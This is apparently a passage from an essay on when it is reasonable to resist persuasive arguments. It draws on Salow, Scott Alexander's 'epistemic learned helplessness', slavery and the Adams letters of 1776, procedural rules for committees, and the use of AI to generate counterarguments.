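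Harman's solution also has a gap, described in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow, 2024). The solution explains why I should listen to Doug once he starts talking, but not why I shouldn't avoid him beforehand, while I still know that he could only mislead me. By the same reasoning, someone sure that slavery was permissible could decide never to open an abolitionist's book. She might think that she can only lose by reading it, because it will either leave her true belief unchanged or take it away.

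Salow argues that she should instead ask whether avoiding the book would be better *if it made a difference*. Avoiding it would make a difference only if the book contained strong evidence against her view, and if she supposes that it does, she is no longer entitled to assume her view is true. She therefore has no reason to think she would be better off without the book.

However, Salow assumes that she will respond rationally to what she reads. He notes that when someone can't expect to do so, avoiding evidence needn't be dogmatic. This justifies staying away from a very skilled persuader, or an altruist's declining to read the novel that turns people into egoists. She needn't already know the answer to have this justification, but she does need some reason to distrust her response to *this* source, beyond expecting to disagree with it.

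### Epistemic learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes a reason to resist arguments one cannot refute. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around his own theories. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other eccentric historians. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

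Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say, and if someone offers him a brilliant argument that they are wrong, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind. He argues from Bayes's theorem that if false arguments in some field convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence of truth, so he should keep the view he started with.

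In experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers were somewhat more persuasive when they argued for true answers. At their success rates, someone who gave a claim a 5% chance of being true should raise that to only about 6% after being persuaded of it. Being persuaded once should therefore carry very little weight, but many small shifts in the same direction could eventually justify a new view if they were independent.

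Alexander's test is one of the few in this debate that a person can apply without knowing the right answer. She can read several gifted advocates of incompatible positions and see whether each convinces her. If they all do, she has reason to doubt her ability to judge such arguments. But his solution, keeping her starting view or deferring to others, assumes that the view she relies on is fairly reliable. That assumption is reasonable in archaeology. On basic moral questions, nobody has shown which group to defer to, and her default is often whatever the people around her think.

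Alexander says he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he is glad that some people never become helpless in this way. Such people are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks they are also the only people who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

### How resistance protected injustice

The objection to these defences is that slaveholders could have used every one of them. They were more certain that slavery was permissible than that every premise of an abolitionist's argument was true. Many believed they knew slavery was permissible, and they could dismiss abolitionists as clever talkers with strange ideas. Men who believed that women should obey their husbands could have used the same defences.

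McPherson asks what would have happened if someone had carefully explained our best arguments against racial and gender inequality to people who regarded it as common sense. He doubts that they could reasonably have kept their beliefs, whether or not they would have been persuaded. He also describes a man from a slave-owning family in the American South, for whom owning people is part of daily life, as it is for everyone he loves. He would find it very painful to believe that they are all doing something monstrous, so he will probably come to believe that they aren't. McPherson calls this *status quo rationalization* and thinks it may also explain why most people are so sure that eating meat is acceptable.

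Defenders of resistance answer that slaveholders didn't know slavery was permissible, because it wasn't, so Fantl's rule never entitled them to dismiss arguments against it. They add that the slaveholders' certainty came from self-interest and so couldn't support a Moorean reply. Both points are correct, but a slaveholder wouldn't have discovered either by consulting his own convictions.

Counting errors also understates the harm of rejecting every surprising moral argument. Suppose that 95 of every 100 such arguments have false conclusions. Someone who rejects all 100 will be right 95% of the time, but if one of the other five is the argument against slavery, her mistake is far worse than that figure suggests. The people who suffer from it are also usually not the ones who judge whether she was sensible.

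Accepting fashionable arguments can be just as harmful. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay points out that the case for compulsory sterilisation convinced all but one of the US Supreme Court justices in *Buck v. Bell*. The dissenter, Pierce Butler, was a conservative Catholic who the student thinks was wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether he had seen the flaw in the argument or was just being stubborn and happened to be right.

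### Abigail and John Adams, 1776

In March 1776 Abigail Adams wrote to her husband John, who was in Philadelphia helping to lead the American colonies toward independence. She asked him to "remember the ladies" in the new laws and not to give husbands unlimited power. She warned that women would otherwise rebel and not consider themselves bound by laws in which they had no voice. The colonists were making the same complaint against Britain. John replied that he could not help laughing, and that men knew better than to repeal their "masculine systems".

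Six weeks later Adams took the argument more seriously in a letter to James Sullivan, a Massachusetts judge who wanted to extend the vote to people without property. Adams agreed that in theory the consent of the people was the only moral foundation of government, and he even asked what gave men the right to govern women without their consent. But he thought that women's delicacy and domestic duties made them unfit for public affairs, and that similar reasons applied to men without property. He warned that if Massachusetts changed its rules, there would be no end to the demands for a vote, which would come from women, boys of twelve and men without a farthing.

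This is close to a Moorean reply. Adams couldn't say where the principle of consent stopped applying, but he was sure it stopped short of these conclusions. Most people today would say he was wrong about women and poor men and right about twelve-year-olds. Under a good rule, he would therefore have accepted two of the three arguments and resisted the other, though all three started from the same premise.

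Comparing confidence would not have helped, because Adams was confident about all three. Asking whether the judges stood to gain from the answer would not have helped either, since men benefited from excluding women and adults from excluding children.

Checking the facts would have worked better. Adams excluded women partly because of what he thought they couldn't do, but Abigail was running the family farm while he was away. He could also have asked people who had been excluded and later included. Every man who denied boys the vote had once been a boy, and few seem to have thought their own exclusion unjust, but none of them had ever been a woman. This test is less reliable for property requirements, because a man who had grown rich might approve of excluding the poor.

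So Adams had ways to discover that his three cases were not alike, though none would have settled the matter. It is also much easier to pick the right rule when one already knows which answers it should give. And he would have needed a reason to apply these tests to a view that seemed to him too obvious to need them.

### Rules for a deliberating body

A committee can adopt procedures that don't require it to know the answer, unlike the rule "resist only when you are right", which it can't follow. Each procedure below guards against a specific kind of error, but would sometimes stop the committee from accepting a true conclusion.

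| Rule | What it guards against | True conclusions it may keep out | Whether anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how widely someone searched for the argument | Selection for appeal | Those whose supporters worked hard to find the best case | Supported by models of selection; the debate and persuasion experiments did not test it |
| Require independent lines of support | An error that nobody can find | Those with only one good argument | Not in those experiments |
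| Give both sides equal search and space | One side's greater resources | Those that take longer to explain | Partly, on factual questions and political opinions |
| Delay adoption | The temporary effect of a persuasive conversation | Urgent ones | Partly; researchers have measured fading, but not whether true conclusions fade less |
| Test the argument on differently composed groups | A shared prejudice | Those that one group refuses to see | Partly, with groups of people and panels of models |
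| Keep decisions reversible | Errors that get past the other rules | Those that work only if people can rely on them | Not in those experiments |

The first rule can make a large difference. Suppose that 6% of arguments for true conclusions are striking, compared with 2% of arguments for false ones. If an advocate offers the first argument she thought of and it is striking, a judge who was 50% confident in its conclusion should become 75% confident. If the argument is the best of 100 independent attempts, the judge should be only about 53% confident, because that many attempts would usually produce a striking argument whether or not its conclusion was true. Salow makes a similar point about newspapers. If one paper reports that Arsenal won and someone then picks out another paper *because* it disagrees, a reader can still believe the first report. The rule's weakness is that a committee usually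 has to take the advocate's word for how hard she searched.

Independent support matters because a hidden error in one argument needn't affect another. In the earlier example, an argument with four premises raised a sceptic's confidence from 5% to 13%. A second, unrelated argument of the same strength would raise it to 31%, and a third to 56%. Abigail Adams argued both that people should have a voice in the laws that bind them and that unlimited power makes tyrants of husbands. But a single demonstrated inconsistency is sometimes enough in ethics, as a single proof is in geometry. A body that always insisted on three arguments would reject some conclusions it had good reason to accept.

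Searching equally hard for arguments on both sides and giving each side equal space has the most experimental support. In the hidden-text debates by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate when both debaters chose from several arguments. In political conversations, holding an AI and human persuaders to the same limits on length and speed removed the AI's advantage. But if nearly all the good arguments are on one side, equal space makes the other side look better than it is.

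Delay helps only if someone uses the time to test the argument. Alexander describes how doctors ignore exciting new findings until many studies have confirmed them, and in medicine the wait produces new evidence. A committee that just waits six months may find that everyone has forgotten the argument, which favours the existing view whether or not it is true. It would do better to spend those months asking the argument's opponents for their best reply.

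Testing arguments on different groups would have exposed the prejudice behind many defences of slavery, provided enslaved people were one of the groups. But requiring every group to agree would have given slaveholders a veto. Disagreement between groups is more useful as a reason to ask who has something to lose.

Reversibility limits the harm from mistakes in both directions, but it also makes good decisions easier to undo. New Jersey's constitution of 1776 gave the vote to all inhabitants with enough property, which in practice included some unmarried women and widows. Women voted there for about thirty years, until the state took the vote away from them in 1807.

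It makes sense for a body to save the full set of six rules for decisions that would be hard to undo, because applying them all can screen out many true conclusions along with the false ones. If each rule independently lets through 80% of true conclusions and 40% of false ones, all six together would let through about 26% of the true conclusions and 0.4% of the false ones.

### Asking an AI for the other side

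Someone who can't refute an argument might ask an AI for counterarguments. This takes almost no effort and would help make the search for arguments more equal between the two sides. Wei Dai objects that the AI's counterarguments may also be optimised to persuade. People can fall for a bad counterargument as easily as for a bad argument, so a person who always asked for the most persuasive reply could end up believing whatever her AI argued for last. Dai adds that such a person's friends might stop sending her their ideas, for fear that her AI would talk her into the opposite view.

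In the same online discussion, another participant suggested a more modest use. Before she read a persuasive letter, the AI could warn her that a different letter could have convinced her of the opposite. This would automate Alexander's experience with the eccentric historians, without the years of reading. Dai replied that the AI could give this warning about nearly every argument, because persuasive counterarguments nearly always exist. If it isn't safe for her to read the counterarguments, the warning doesn't help her decide what to believe.

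Dai seems right that such a warning can't separate good arguments from bad ones. She could still learn from it how little to trust her own conviction on that subject. For factual claims, she could ask which ones she can check herself and how, which would be more useful than a rebuttal. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much less persuasive in support of conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate claims. Such an instruction would help less with a disputed moral premise, since there may be no inaccurate claim to remove.

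### Acting without being convinced

A committee that can neither refute an argument nor believe its conclusion still has to decide how to act. McPherson suggests a precautionary principle, which says that people have a reason to avoid an act if they have strong reasons, even if not decisive ones, to think it is wrong. The committee could then refuse to approve a cage because it might be cruel, without first deciding that it is.

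This would have favoured the abolitionists, but it also helps a manipulative persuader, who then needs to create only serious doubt, not belief. Sometimes every option might be wrong. A hospital that stops a treatment because of a troubling argument may be abandoning the patients who need it.

The principle is most useful when the committee applies it to its existing practice. Rules for resisting new arguments usually treat that practice as the safe choice, though no one may ever have tested it against those rules. The committee could ask how widely anyone searched for arguments against its present cages, whether the case for them has more than one independent line of support, and whether anyone outside the industry finds it convincing. If the case for the present cages does no better on these questions than the case for replacing them, their already being in use is little reason to keep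 them.
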